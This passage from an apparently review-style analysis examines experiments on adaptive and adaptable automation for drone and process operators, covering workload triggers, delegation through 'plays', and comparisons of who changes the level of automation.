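The expected times probably made the comparison less informative. Participants took 3.8 seconds on average to click on a red aircraft, but the window began at six seconds, so an ordinary click counted as fast. With a weight of 5, one such click took the tally from its restart value to zero. Miller suggests that a missed aircraft could raise the level at once and that better performance afterwards could lower it again. With these windows, that improvement could have been just one ordinary click on the next aircraft. The planning tasks had a similar problem. The average time for assigning targets counted as slow and the average time for approving routes counted as fast, so the two halves of one job tended to move the tally in opposite directions.

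Across the two groups, participants spent 70% of their time at level 1 and only 13% at level 3. Miller regards time at level 1 as desirable because it keeps the operator involved. But participants counted the diamonds correctly in only 62% of pictures at level 1, compared with 72% at level 2 and 86% at level 3. The levels can't be compared cleanly, because the algorithm moved people up when they were slow. Still, keeping operators involved seems to have made them considerably less accurate on the one task whose level of automation the algorithm adjusted.

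### An aid that switches on halfway through

The 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues used a simpler trigger. Sixteen participants supervised a drone and a ground robot on five-minute missions, identifying targets, sending the robot around obstacles and answering radio calls. They also had to press a key whenever a symbol on the map moved, a change people are bad at noticing. In a preliminary experiment, participants had noticed only 13% of the moves that occurred while the robot's status bar was flashing, and 35% of those while they were working with the drone.

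The researchers used these moves as a running test of situation awareness. Halfway through each adaptive mission, after four moves, the computer compared the participant's score with a threshold of 50%. If the score was too low, an aid identified the drone's targets for the rest of the mission. In static missions, the aid came on at the same point regardless of the score, and in manual missions it never came on.

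| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves noticed after the halfway point | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly after the halfway point | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants also answered more radio calls in the adaptive missions than in the static ones. The differences between adaptive and static automation were statistically significant except on the awareness questions. Parasuraman and colleagues give the improvement in noticing moves as 54% in one passage and 34% in another, but the increase from 42.9 to 57.8 is about 35%.

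These figures are weaker evidence for adaptive automation than they seem, because the two kinds of mission were almost identical. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the participant's low score turned on the aid at the same moment as in a static mission. The trigger changed what happened in only four missions, so it cannot explain most of the 15-point advantage. Chance or the participants' expectations may have contributed.

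Parasuraman and colleagues also report that adaptive automation evened out performance. In the first set of adaptive missions with an easier radio task, 13 participants scored too low and received the aid. They then did as well as the three who had not needed it. The aid probably helped, but a test with only four moves is imprecise. People who do badly on it are partly unlucky, so they tend to do better next time even without help.

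De Visser and Parasuraman reported a related pair of experiments in 2011. In one, the automation responded to task load instead of the participant's performance. Participants had more trust and self-confidence, and a lower workload, with adaptive automation than with static automation or no aid. In the other, which used aids of low, medium and high reliability, people and the aid together did better than either alone. People may trust an aid more when it appears only at busy times because they see it mainly when it is useful, though the ratings can't confirm this explanation.

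### How triggers go wrong

An adaptive system can cycle rapidly between levels because the aid changes what the trigger measures. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* compares an aid driven by the operator's workload to a thermostat, which uses feedback to hold a room at a steady temperature. A thermostat that turned the heating on just below 20 degrees and off just above it would keep switching, so engineers leave a gap between the two temperatures. Without such a gap, an adaptive aid takes over some of the work and the operator speeds up. The level of automation then falls, and the returning work slows the operator down again.

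The range of the tally provides the gap in the Air Force algorithm. Miller's weights made this range too narrow, because one fast or slow response to an important task could change the level when the tally was at its restart value. Miller suggested raising the upper limit from 8 to 12 and restarting the tally at 8. One slow response to a red aircraft would still raise the level (8 + 5 = 13), but lowering it would take two fast ones.

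Each change also takes some of the operator's attention. In Miller's experiment, a line of text below the map announced each change, and an operator looking elsewhere could easily miss the message and make a mode error. But in an early laboratory experiment, in which 24 non-pilots did three flight tasks that each alternated between manual and automatic control, the short cycles improved performance, and the researchers found no loss when manual control returned.

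Operators can also influence the trigger by choosing which tasks to do first. In the 2012 experiment, one participant said they finished the warning lights quickly because they were easier than the pictures. Many others admitted neglecting the pictures, which had the highest priority at the time, in favour of tasks that often took a single click. With equal weights, each quick click lowered the tally as much as a quick answer to a picture did, so the level stayed low and the operator appeared to be doing well while the most important work was delayed. Miller's weights reduce this problem because it takes six quick clicks on warning lights to cancel one slow planning task.

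Workload can stay high after the level has changed. An operator who has just received help still has old requests to deal with and has to find out what happened in the meantime. In Miller's experiment, timing for a picture began when it entered the queue. If a picture waited 12 seconds and the operator then answered it in three, the response counted as slow because the total was 15 seconds. A backlog could therefore keep pushing the level up after the busy period was over. Measuring performance over a longer time lengthens this delay, but over a shorter time a single slip is more likely to trigger a change.

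Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell looked for a better performance trigger using data from three experiments, with 10, 38 and 40 operators of a simulated industrial process. They varied which tasks the computer measured, what standard it compared performance against, and how far performance had to slip before the level changed. None of the versions was convincingly effective. They were generally better at preventing misses, where an operator who needs help doesn't get it, than false alarms, where an operator gets help without needing it. To the researchers' surprise, performance on the main tasks was usually a better guide than performance on secondary tasks. They concluded that an effective performance trigger may be difficult to design for very complex work. The Air Force group was still adjusting its own algorithm when *Performance-Based Adaptive Automation* (Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues, 2021)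 compared versions that monitored two and six types of task.

Automation can change its level at the right time and still help with the wrong part of the job. *What to Automate* (2013) describes an experiment in which operators of a ground vehicle did visually demanding work. Some had a sound alert, which reduced the visual demands, and others had a driving aid, which helped with a part of the job that was not overloaded. The level of each aid was either fixed or changed with the demands of the task. The alert improved performance, although the operators felt more time pressure and effort. When the level of the driving aid changed with demand, workload rose and performance fell.

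### Physiological triggers in 2025 and 2026

Physiological triggers would avoid the problem of operators choosing easy tasks, since the computer would measure strain during any task. Researchers have built prototypes for aviation. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) presents a cockpit guidance system that is based on a large language model and adapts to the pilot's mental state. It was tested with novice and expert pilots. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) presents a flight trainer based on a similar idea.

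Many of these systems use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Software classifies the recording, for instance as high or low workload. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* lists earlier simulated-flight studies whose classifiers were right between 75% and 86% of the time. One classifier reached 82.6% on pilots whose data had not been used to train it. *One size does not fit all* reports continuous workload estimates from as little as 12 seconds of physiological data, but describes using such estimates to switch on automation as only theoretically possible.

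Even an accuracy of 83% would produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator is overloaded a tenth of the time, and the classifier takes a reading every 12 seconds and is right 83% of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. Of its 300 readings an hour, 30 would be taken during overload. The classifier would detect overload in 25 of those, but it would also report overload in 46 of the other 270, so nearly two in three of its alarms would be false. The designer could require several alarms in a row before the level changes, but then the operator would get help later.

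Accuracy can also fall sharply when the work is more realistic. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots on a simulated mission. The pilots reported more mental effort as the mission went on, but their brain activity, heart rate and skin measurements did not reliably distinguish the workload conditions. Together, they explained only 2.2% of the variation in the pilots' workload ratings. The researchers attributed this partly to large differences between pilots and to how pilots manage their own workload. The conditions also differed only modestly, which may have made them hard to tell apart.

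Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, combined brain, heart and eye measurements from 14 airline pilots in a simulator, because each method has drawbacks when used alone. In actual flight, the pilot's movements, the equipment and the cockpit itself still limit the use of such measurements, according to *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*.

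For these reasons, Vogl and colleagues used a workload model in their experiment with Army aviators. They had physiological recordings from the same aviators, but considered it technically infeasible at present to base decisions about automation on such noisy signals. Better sensors would solve only part of the problem. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, argues that detecting a change in the operator does not establish what the change means, what it will lead to, or whether automation should step in. He proposes separate evidence requirements for each stage between the sensor and the decision to act. For example, if a drone operator's pupils widen, the operator may be overloaded, or may have just spotted the truck they were looking for. In the second case, automation that took over the picture task would interrupt someone who was doing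 it well.

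## How operators set the level themselves in adaptable automation

In adaptable automation, operators change the level themselves, so it doesn't change automatically when their pupils widen for some reason other than overload. But changing the level takes work, often when, as Rouse argued, operators have the least attention to spare. The amount of work depends on what the interface lets them adjust.

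### From a single task to a whole mission

The smallest adjustment an operator can make is to change the level of automation for one task. In one Air Force experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants could open a window and pick a new level for the picture task whenever they liked. An operator can also adjust an automatic planner's goals, for instance by putting fuel economy ahead of covering new ground. The planner then ranks the possible plans differently, which changes the drones' routes without the operator giving any drone a direct order.

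Operators can make a larger adjustment by calling a play, a named routine that starts a series of automated steps, sometimes for several vehicles at once. The name comes from a sports team's playbook, which lets a coach direct every player with one short call. An operator could use one command to start a road-watching play that sets the flight paths and cameras of two drones.

Miller and Parasuraman make the best-known case for plays in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. They want people to delegate to machines much as a supervisor delegates to staff, with instructions that are sometimes broad and sometimes detailed. They argue that this flexibility can improve situation awareness and performance and keep workload more balanced. They also redefine "level of automation", replacing the single number with a pattern of roles and permissions attached to particular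 tasks. No single number could describe an arrangement in which a drone may choose its own route but needs approval before it leaves its assigned area.

Christopher Miller (not the Miller who wrote the thesis on triggers) distinguishes five kinds of instruction in *Delegation Architectures*. The examples below are illustrative.

| What the operator gives | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
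| A goal | Get a picture of the bridge by noon | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Fly the usual road patrol | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Things to avoid | Stay out of this valley | Avoid them if possible, or report that it can't |
| Things to include | Use the second drone and come back along the river | Include them if possible, or report that it can't |
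| Priorities | Finding new targets matters more than saving fuel | Choose the actions that best fit the priorities |

The choice between a goal and a plan matters most when something unexpected happens. If cloud hides the bridge, a drone given a goal can try another angle, while a drone given a plan keeps flying its patrol and photographs only cloud. A goal therefore saves the operator more work later, but it also gives the machine more freedom to do something the operator didn't intend.

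### One instruction from command to flight

Miller follows one instruction through a prototype that his company developed with Honeywell Laboratories for planning combat drone missions. The prototype's central part is a shared task model, a stored outline of each play and the smaller tasks within it. The operator's screen and the planning software both use this outline, so a command refers to the same tasks in both.

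The operator first picks one of three plays on the screen, in this case "Airfield Denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. In the task model, this play consists of an approach, an attack and a return, and may include an attack on air defences. The operator must then click on the map to mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. They can also choose the aircraft or leave that to the planner.

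The operator can now press a button marked "Finish Plan". The planner fills in the missing steps and checks whether the aircraft can carry them out. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, the planner reports this instead of producing a plan.

An operator who wants more control can edit the plan before handing it over. For example, the operator can open the approach and choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed. Further menus cover details such as altitude limits on takeoff, down to the simplest actions the flight software can perform. The menus list only options that are feasible at that point. After any of these edits, the operator can hand the rest to the planner.

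During execution, a separate program makes small adjustments to the finished plan as conditions change, while control software flies the aircraft. Miller reports that an operator could create a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, presumably the play and its four locations. A cautious operator could use the same screen to specify nearly everything.

However, this prototype was for planning before takeoff, when nobody is waiting for an answer. Miller was still working on versions for drones already in the air, where a standard play may not fit the situation. For instance, a drone circling in a holding pattern does not need the takeoff step, so the software has to recognise this or the operator has to remove the step.

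### Opinions and timings from FLEX-IT

The Air Force developed its own version of delegation for drones in flight, called FLEX-IT (Flexible Levels of Execution-Interface Technologies). Operators can fly by hand with a stick and throttle, give a spoken command for one short manoeuvre, or call a higher-level play that starts planning and then automates the steps. A NASA presentation gives "hook left" as an example of a short manoeuvre and applies the same range of control to cars. A passenger might nudge the car farther from a wall or tell it to take them home by the fastest route.

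A method known as the "noodle" falls between manual flying and the spoken commands. The operator moves the stick and throttle to bend a line extending from the drone's nose on the map, and the drone then flies along it. The patent *Method and apparatus for operator supervision and direction of highly autonomous vehicles* describes two such lines, one for the path the computer predicts and one for the path the pilot proposes.

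Nineteen drone operators gave FLEX-IT favourable ratings and comments after seeing storyboards and a demonstration. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that it let operators work with automation intuitively and move smoothly between levels. In later 90-minute sessions, pilots and video gamers thought aloud while trying a version for several drones. They also found it promising but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use. These opinions suggest that operators would be willing to try such a system, but they don't show that operators would complete missions faster or make fewer mistakes with it.

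Ruff and Calhoun reported that participants in a small experiment typically needed less than a minute to construct a future flight path with the noodle. They compared these times with an estimate of how long the paths would take to fly and suggested that typical operations would need 90% less attention.

The sketching times were measured, but the 90% saving assumes that an operator flying by hand can do nothing else, and that an operator who has sketched a path can ignore the drone until it reaches the end. Suppose a path takes one minute to sketch and ten minutes to fly. If the operator also glances at the drone for ten seconds in each of those ten minutes, the flight takes 160 seconds of attention in total, and the saving falls to 73%. The noodle would also save less compared with having the drone follow a route of preset points, which many drones can do without help.

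### Plays compared with manual control

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, measured how plays affect performance in a NASA study. They recruited six pairs of friends or co-workers, all young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had no experience operating drones. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones during eight-minute missions. One partner watched the entrance to a downtown building while the other watched a suburban road, and either could ask the other to hand over a drone.

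The participants had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones and answer text messages. Sometimes a gun appeared on a military vehicle, which made it a high-value target. The participants then had to find the vehicle with a second drone's camera before firing on it.

Every pair worked under three conditions. With manual control, participants steered each drone and camera separately. With tools, they also had aids for managing the cameras, including one that pointed two drones' cameras at the same spot. With plays, they could call three routines. One kept drones circling a place with their cameras on it, and another sent them to patrol a road. The third locked the cameras on a target and put the laser and missile on standby, but the participant still had to fire.

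| Measure | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against high-value targets | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack one downtown (seconds) | 64.5 | 32.2 | 33.1 |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Text messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a text message (seconds) | 28.4 | 32.1 | 23.6 |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Fern and colleagues report that performance was best overall with plays, but the difference in overall score between plays and manual control was not statistically significant. They have stronger evidence that plays nearly halved the time to attack a target downtown and helped participants mark more civilian vehicles. The overall score did not take speed into account, so it may understate the benefit of plays. However, participants answered fewer messages with plays than under manual control, perhaps because they concentrated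 too narrowly on the cameras. Workload ratings did not differ. Having five drones instead of three raised the score from 55% to 62%, a larger gain than using plays instead of manual control.

Usefulness ratings can be a poor guide to performance. Despite the poor result for the tools, participants gave tools and plays the same average rating, 6.75 out of 7. Many still felt that the tools had made it harder to attack targets. Fern and colleagues think that participants needed more practice to learn when each tool would help. It was easier to see when to use the plays because they matched the mission almost exactly, with one for the building, one for the road and one for the attack. Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to fit a mission whose tasks keep changing. The sample was also small, and partners affected each other's results by sharing drones.

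### Choosing what the planner pursues

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues had thirty people at MIT each supervise two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. An automated planner proposed schedules, which the operator accepted, rejected or modified. Only the operator could identify targets and approve missile launches.

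One group of ten operators used a planner with a fixed formula for ranking schedules. The other two groups could change the formula during the mission by choosing among five objectives: covering new ground, doing the searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these groups could select only one objective at a time, and the other could select any combination. Selected objectives had a weight of 1 and unselected ones 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when unselected.

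In a simplified example, schedule A would cover 80% of the area and track 20% of the targets, while schedule B would cover 40% and track 90%. If the planner adds up each schedule's weighted percentages, the operator's selection determines which schedule it proposes.

| Objective selected | Score for schedule A | Score for schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| Covering new ground | 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.81 | 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.445 |
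| Tracking targets | 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 0.24 | 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.90 = 0.92 |
| Both | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 | 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30 |

Each participant did two 20-minute missions, one with the same orders throughout and one with new orders every five minutes. The three groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking targets or hostile targets destroyed. But participants who could combine objectives answered questions about the mission more accurately than those limited to one, and both groups with adjustable planners were better than the fixed group at updating the status of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived.

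The group limited to one objective did especially well when the orders had a single aim. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding new targets was the priority, this group found more of them than the others. But its members changed the objectives an average of 28.3 times per mission, about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine objectives. Four of its ten members complained in writing about the restriction.

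Three members of the single-objective group also destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody else did. Clare and colleagues suggest that the frequent changes made errors more likely. Each error required two decisions by the same operator, who had to select the objective of destroying hostile targets before the planner would schedule an attack, and then approve the missile. Three errors are weak evidence, because all three would fall in the same group about one time in eleven even if the display made no difference.

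Participants who could combine objectives gave the highest ratings to their own performance and confidence, although they did not achieve more in the mission overall. Clare and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions in advance. Participants gave their highest rating to the display that let them control the planner's formula most, but they made the best plans, judged by mission time and target value, with a display that lacked that control. They had also considered risk and other factors that this measure left out. An operator who adjusts a planner may therefore get a plan that fits their own aims better but scores worse on the official ones.

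### When delegation saves time

Delegating work can save operators time, but it also takes time. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) proposed an interface that lets operators decide when to hand work to several robots, but warned that it might increase operators' workload or slow their switching between tasks. In a comparison by Kidwell and colleagues, participants took slightly longer over pictures when they had to set the level of automation themselves. However, the MIT operators who could adjust the objectives did not spend significantly more time on the scheduling screen than those who could not.

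A change of level saves time overall when:

number of tasks done at the new level × time saved on each > time spent changing the level

Suppose a higher level of automation cuts the time for each picture from 12 seconds to seven. The operator needs eight seconds to notice the need for help, open the window and choose the level, and another eight to change it back later. After three pictures, they have saved 15 seconds, but changing the level has taken 16. The change saves time overall only from the fourth picture, so if a picture arrives every 30 seconds, the busy period has to last about two minutes.

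The operator also has to spend the first eight seconds changing the level before saving any time. An operator whose four drones each need 30 seconds of attention every two minutes has no free time, so one drone has to wait while they change the level. Changing the level therefore works better for operators who see a busy period coming and do it in advance.

If the operator waits for a quiet moment to change back, switching takes up only eight seconds of the busy period, which they make up by the second picture. But once it's quiet, they may have forgotten about the setting. Suppose that at the higher level they check less carefully and get one more picture in 20 wrong. If 40 pictures come in during the next quiet hour, the forgotten setting causes two extra errors and saves 200 seconds that the operator didn't need. An adaptable system stays at the higher level until somebody notices, while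 an adaptive one could lower it automatically.

The operator can recover the time spent on a play faster because one instruction covers many steps. If a play requires five selections of three seconds each, the operator spends 15 seconds on it. If the play then does half of the 30 seconds of work that one drone needs every two minutes, the operator recovers those 15 seconds in two minutes. The operator saves less time if they have to correct the plan or keep checking that the machine has interpreted the instruction correctly.

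### The levels people choose

Even when changing the level is easy, people may not choose the level that would help them most. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) studied whether the choice depends on attentional control, a person's ability to focus on what matters and to shift attention between tasks. They gave 303 students a questionnaire measuring attentional control and asked how much of an imaginary detection task each would leave to a computer that was right 90% of the time. Students with low attentional control wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the work on average, compared with 61.5% for those with high attentional control, a small but statistically significant difference.

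Eighteen students from each group then did a real detection task. They saw lines flash on a screen and heard tones through earphones, and had to pick out the shorter ones as targets. In some sessions they were responsible for both kinds of signal, and in others for only one. They could switch among four levels of automation at any time and were told to choose whichever would help them do best.

| Level | Who identifies the targets |
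|---|---|
| 1 | The person, without help |
| 2 | The person, who can change their answer after the machine gives its own |
| 3 | The person first for signals on the left, as at level 2; the machine first for those on the right, as at level 4 |
| 4 | The machine, unless the person vetoes its answer within three seconds |

Students with low attentional control spent about 44% of their time at level 4 and about 14% at level 1, compared with 29% and 30% for the others. This matches the questionnaire, but the difference in the two groups' choices was not statistically significant. Attentional control predicted what people said they wanted more clearly than what they chose. Both groups used level 4 more when they handled lines and tones together. They almost never used level 3, perhaps because keeping track of two ways of working took too much effort.

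In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students to level 2 or level 4 and did not let them change levels. They measured accuracy with *d′*, which is zero for someone who can't tell targets from other signals and rises as they get better at it. Students at level 4 averaged 2.27, compared with 1.77 at level 2. The benefit of level 4 did not depend reliably on attentional control.

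| Signal | *d′* when students chose the level | *d′* when researchers assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| Tones | 2.16 | 2.84 |
| Lines | 1.14 | 1.37 |

Thropp and colleagues conclude that students performed better with assigned levels. They suggest that students who chose their level were distracted by managing it, didn't realise when they needed more help, or preferred a way of working that wasn't the most effective. But the two columns come from separate experiments, and Thropp and colleagues did not test the difference statistically. The figures for students who chose also seem to include answers given before they saw the machine's, while the figures for assigned levels cover only final answers. This would exaggerate the advantage of assigned levels. A fairer test would randomly assign people from the same group either to choose a level or to receive one.

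We can better judge how well people chose by comparing their results with the machine's own accuracy. A machine that correctly identifies 90% of targets and 90% of other signals has a *d′* of about 2.56. For the lines, students in both experiments would have done much better on average by accepting all the machine's answers. Those who could choose used level 4 more for lines than for tones, so they seem to have recognised which task was harder for them, but they still did too much of it themselves. Some told the researchers that they generally trusted their own decisions and found it reassuring to have the machine's suggestions as well.

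## Experiments that compare system-made and operator-made changes

Thropp and colleagues compared students who chose their own level of automation with students who had no choice, but the machine never changed the level itself. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes Rouse's 1988 argument for adaptive automation, which called it "quite likely" that the aid would have to start changes in level because the operator is already too busy. To test that prediction, researchers have to compare how people do the same task when the system changes the level and when the operator does.

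Changing the level of automation requires detecting that a change is needed, deciding what to change, and making the change. A fully adaptive system does all three, while under fully adaptable automation the operator does. Several of the experiments below divide these steps, usually by having the computer detect the need and the operator do the rest. Rouse's prediction is mainly about detecting the need, so an experiment of that kind doesn't fully test it.

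### An algorithm and its operators in the same simulator

Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman made the full comparison in 2012, in the Air Force simulator used in the studies of neighbouring tasks and performance triggers. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005), by the simulator's designers, had defined several levels of automation for each of four jobs: dividing tasks among the drones, planning routes, analysing pictures and controlling weapons. Kidwell and colleagues varied the level only for analysing pictures. In some missions the performance algorithm set this level, and in others the participants could set it at any time from a window on the screen. The study compared each participant under both arrangements.

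When participants set the level of automation themselves, they did slightly better at the separate task of noticing unexpected changes and had more confidence in their decisions. However, they rated their workload higher and took slightly longer over each picture. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the extra time to the work of managing the level, which the algorithm otherwise does.

They suggest that the same work explains the better detection. An operator who has to keep deciding how much help they need must look up from the pictures now and then and assess the mission, which might keep them alert to things they aren't expecting. If so, a designer who removed this extra workload would also make the operator somewhat less alert.

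This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that participants may have given themselves more automation than the algorithm gave them, and the experiment can't separate the two. Ruff and Calhoun report that highly extraverted participants chose the highest level and less extraverted ones a medium level. The asymmetric version of the algorithm was designed to keep people at lower levels. If Kidwell and colleagues used similar settings, participants probably had more help with the pictures when they set the level themselves, and so had more time to watch for changes.

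The levels of automation in use can make a large difference to accuracy. In Miller's thesis experiment, participants spent most of their time at level 1, which gives an average accuracy of about 67% across the three levels. If they had split their time equally between levels 2 and 3, with the same accuracy at each level, their average would have been 79%, a 12-point gain that would not depend on who had chosen the levels.

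More automation could even explain why participants took longer on some pictures. At the highest level, they had to respond only if they wanted to veto the computer's recommendation. A participant who agreed with it could let the time limit run out, which was 20 seconds in Miller's version. If the recorded time includes that wait, a picture that took no effort would count as slow.

The number of changes is another possible cause. In the 2013 experiment that replaced the algorithm with a clock, Ruff and colleagues found no significant difference in performance, so any change of level might make people more alert, whoever makes it. If participants changed the level more often than the algorithm did, they would have had this benefit more often. Opening the window might also help, since a person who looks away from the pictures to find it may glance at the rest of the screen.

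### Conditions that would separate the explanations

Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked design for testing performance triggers. It could be adapted to compare system-made and operator-made changes by replaying one participant's choices of automation level to another participant. Two more groups would show which part of making a change matters.

| Group | Who chooses the level | What the participant does at each change |
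|---|---|---|
| Operator control | The participant | Opens the window and selects the level |
| Replay | A previous participant | Nothing; the computer makes the change |
| Replay with a key press | A previous participant | Selects the level that the computer names |
| Replay with an unrelated question | A previous participant | Opens a similar window and answers a question that has no effect on the level |

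If the plain replay group noticed as many unexpected events as the operator control group, the levels or their timing would explain the benefit. If only the plain replay group did worse, an occasional interruption would probably be enough to keep people alert. Ruff and Calhoun's explanation would gain support if people who chose the level did better than all three other groups.

Even that result would leave some doubt, because a replayed change that suits the mission may come at a bad time for a person who is faster or slower than the one who made it. Researchers could avoid this by replaying each participant's own changes in a later mission, though by then the participant would have had more practice and might remember the first mission. They would need to use both kinds of replay or vary the order of the missions.

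Some evidence suggests that choice by itself does little. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information the automation gave about itself. People used the automation more accurately when it gave them more information, but those who could choose the amount were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting. This is only weak evidence that the benefit in Kidwell's experiment came from something other than having a choice, because choosing what a display shows is a smaller responsibility than choosing who does the work.

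### Extraversion and the choice of level

Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation between extraversion and the chosen level very strong. Of the two levels that participants favoured, the highest was a form of management by exception and the medium one a form of management by consent. Under adaptable automation, an operator's personality may therefore determine whether a recommendation goes through when nobody has time to review it.

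It also means that the "operator control" treatment varied between participants. For some, the experiment in effect compared the algorithm with management by exception, and for others, with management by consent. An average over both groups could hide a benefit for one and a disadvantage for the other.

The correlation needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The personality questionnaire in this series of experiments measured five traits. If none of them were actually related to the chosen level, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one would reach significance at the usual 5% threshold. A very strong correlation is less likely to be due to chance than a marginal one, but strong correlations arise by chance more often in small samples.

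In an earlier experiment in the same simulator, the link between personality and performance depended on the task and the level of automation. The 12 participants filled in questionnaires on personality, stress, attentional control, desire for control and tendency to trust. Those who scored high on the trait that Ruff and Calhoun call Emotion were more accurate at routing the drones at either level of automation. They were also more accurate at dividing up the tasks, but only when that job was highly automated. The results from Thropp's students are another reason for caution, because their attentional control predicted the level of automation they said they wanted better than the level they picked.

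### Who switches the gauges

An earlier NASA-funded study, *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), tested a condition similar to the key-press condition. Seventeen students ran a fictional plant. They had to keep the water in two reservoirs between 25 and 75 units, reset any of four gauges that rose above a red line, and click on a coloured bar whenever it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauge task.

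The students used five methods of switching. In one, they could press a key to hand over the gauges or take them back at any time. In two others, the computer took over when performance slipped, and the student decided when to take the gauges back. In the last two, the computer switched in both directions and announced each switch with a tone and a change on the display. One method in each pair reacted only to the reservoirs, while the other also reacted when the student missed more than 10% of gauge warnings or was unusually slow to click on the bar four times in a row.

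The figures below average the two versions of each computer method.

| Measure | Student switches both ways | Computer takes over, student takes back | Computer switches both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen updates with the gauges automated | 18.7 | 52.9 | 30.1 |
| Gauge warnings handled | 86% | 93% | 87% |
| Mistaken key presses, as a share of automated updates | 1.4% | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Points | 1,714 | 1,469 | 1,588 |
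| Points with credit for the computer's resets | 1,872 | 1,901 | 1,860 |

The students scored highest when they did the switching, but the scoring rules favoured them. A student earned 20 points for resetting a gauge by hand and nothing when the computer did it, and the instructions explained that manual control could earn more. Montgomery therefore estimated how many gauges the computer had reset and added 20 points for each, which eliminated the students' lead. This correction is also imperfect, because students might have handed over the gauges more often if they had known that automated resets would count.

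The choice of trigger mattered more than who did the switching. When the computer switched both ways, the corrected score was 1,944 if it reacted to all three tasks and 1,777 if it reacted only to the reservoirs. Students who did their own switching scored 1,872, about midway between. A comparison of one adaptive system with one adaptable system can therefore favor either one, depending on how good the trigger is. This applies to Kidwell's experiment, which compared operators with a single kind of trigger.

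No method of handing over the gauges improved control of the reservoirs, which was the main task. Students caught more gauge warnings when the computer took over the gauges and left the students to take them back. Some of that gain may arise because the computer takes the gauges away when a student is doing badly, which leaves the student with the easier moments.

Operator control has a clearer advantage when it comes to mistaken key presses. Montgomery counted a mode error whenever a student pressed a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges. Students made about one such error every four work periods when they did the switching themselves, compared with about three per period when the computer took over on its own. The rates in the table are adjusted for the amount of automation, so students weren't making fewer errors just because they used it less.

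But some of these errors may have little to do with confusion. A student who sees a gauge cross the line and reaches for the key to reset it will make a "mode error" if the computer takes control half a second before the student presses the key. A student who controls the switching would normally finish the reset before switching. The more often the computer switches, the more often it will interrupt an action. An interrupted action can still do harm in a real plant. A short warning before the change might prevent this, but a clearer display wouldn't.

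Montgomery's second experiment, with 18 students, tested a version in which the computer signals that a switch is due and the operator makes it. A tone told students when to hand over the gauges and when to take them back, but the mode didn't change until they pressed a key. If a student ignored the tone, the mode display went from white to blue, then green, yellow and red. These students made no more mode errors than those in the trials where the computer took over by itself. In the first experiment, students had made more mode errors when the computer switched in both directions. Montgomery concludes that involving the operator in each switch probably removed the difference.

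That conclusion rests on comparing two experiments with different students and different levels of difficulty, and on finding no significant difference in the second. Still, it fits the first experiment, where people who pressed the key themselves had the lowest error rate. It also suggests that pressing the key may be enough to keep track of the level, even when someone else has worked out when to press it.

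Students who received signals handled about 90% of gauge warnings, compared with 95% when the computer took over without asking. They had the gauges automated for 39 updates per period, compared with 63 under automatic takeover, so they seem to have ignored or delayed acting on some of the signals. Scores were significantly higher when the signal came only after performance had stayed poor for two updates than when the computer took over at the first slip. Operator control without signals also produced significantly higher scores than takeover at the first slip, though the scoring rules again rewarded manual work.

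### Tired operators and sudden workload

Montgomery's work periods lasted less than ten minutes, too short for anyone to become bored or tired. Hancock and colleagues had favoured operator control in 1991, but Harris and colleagues had found in 1993 and 1994 that it worked less well when operators were tired or when the workload rose suddenly.

Both findings fit Rouse's argument. A sudden rise leaves the operator no time to change the level beforehand. A tired operator may have time but not notice that they need help, or not make the effort. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites earlier evidence that people are overconfident and inaccurate when estimating their own performance and workload. An operator who is doing worse than they think will ask for help too late, even if the switch is easy to use.

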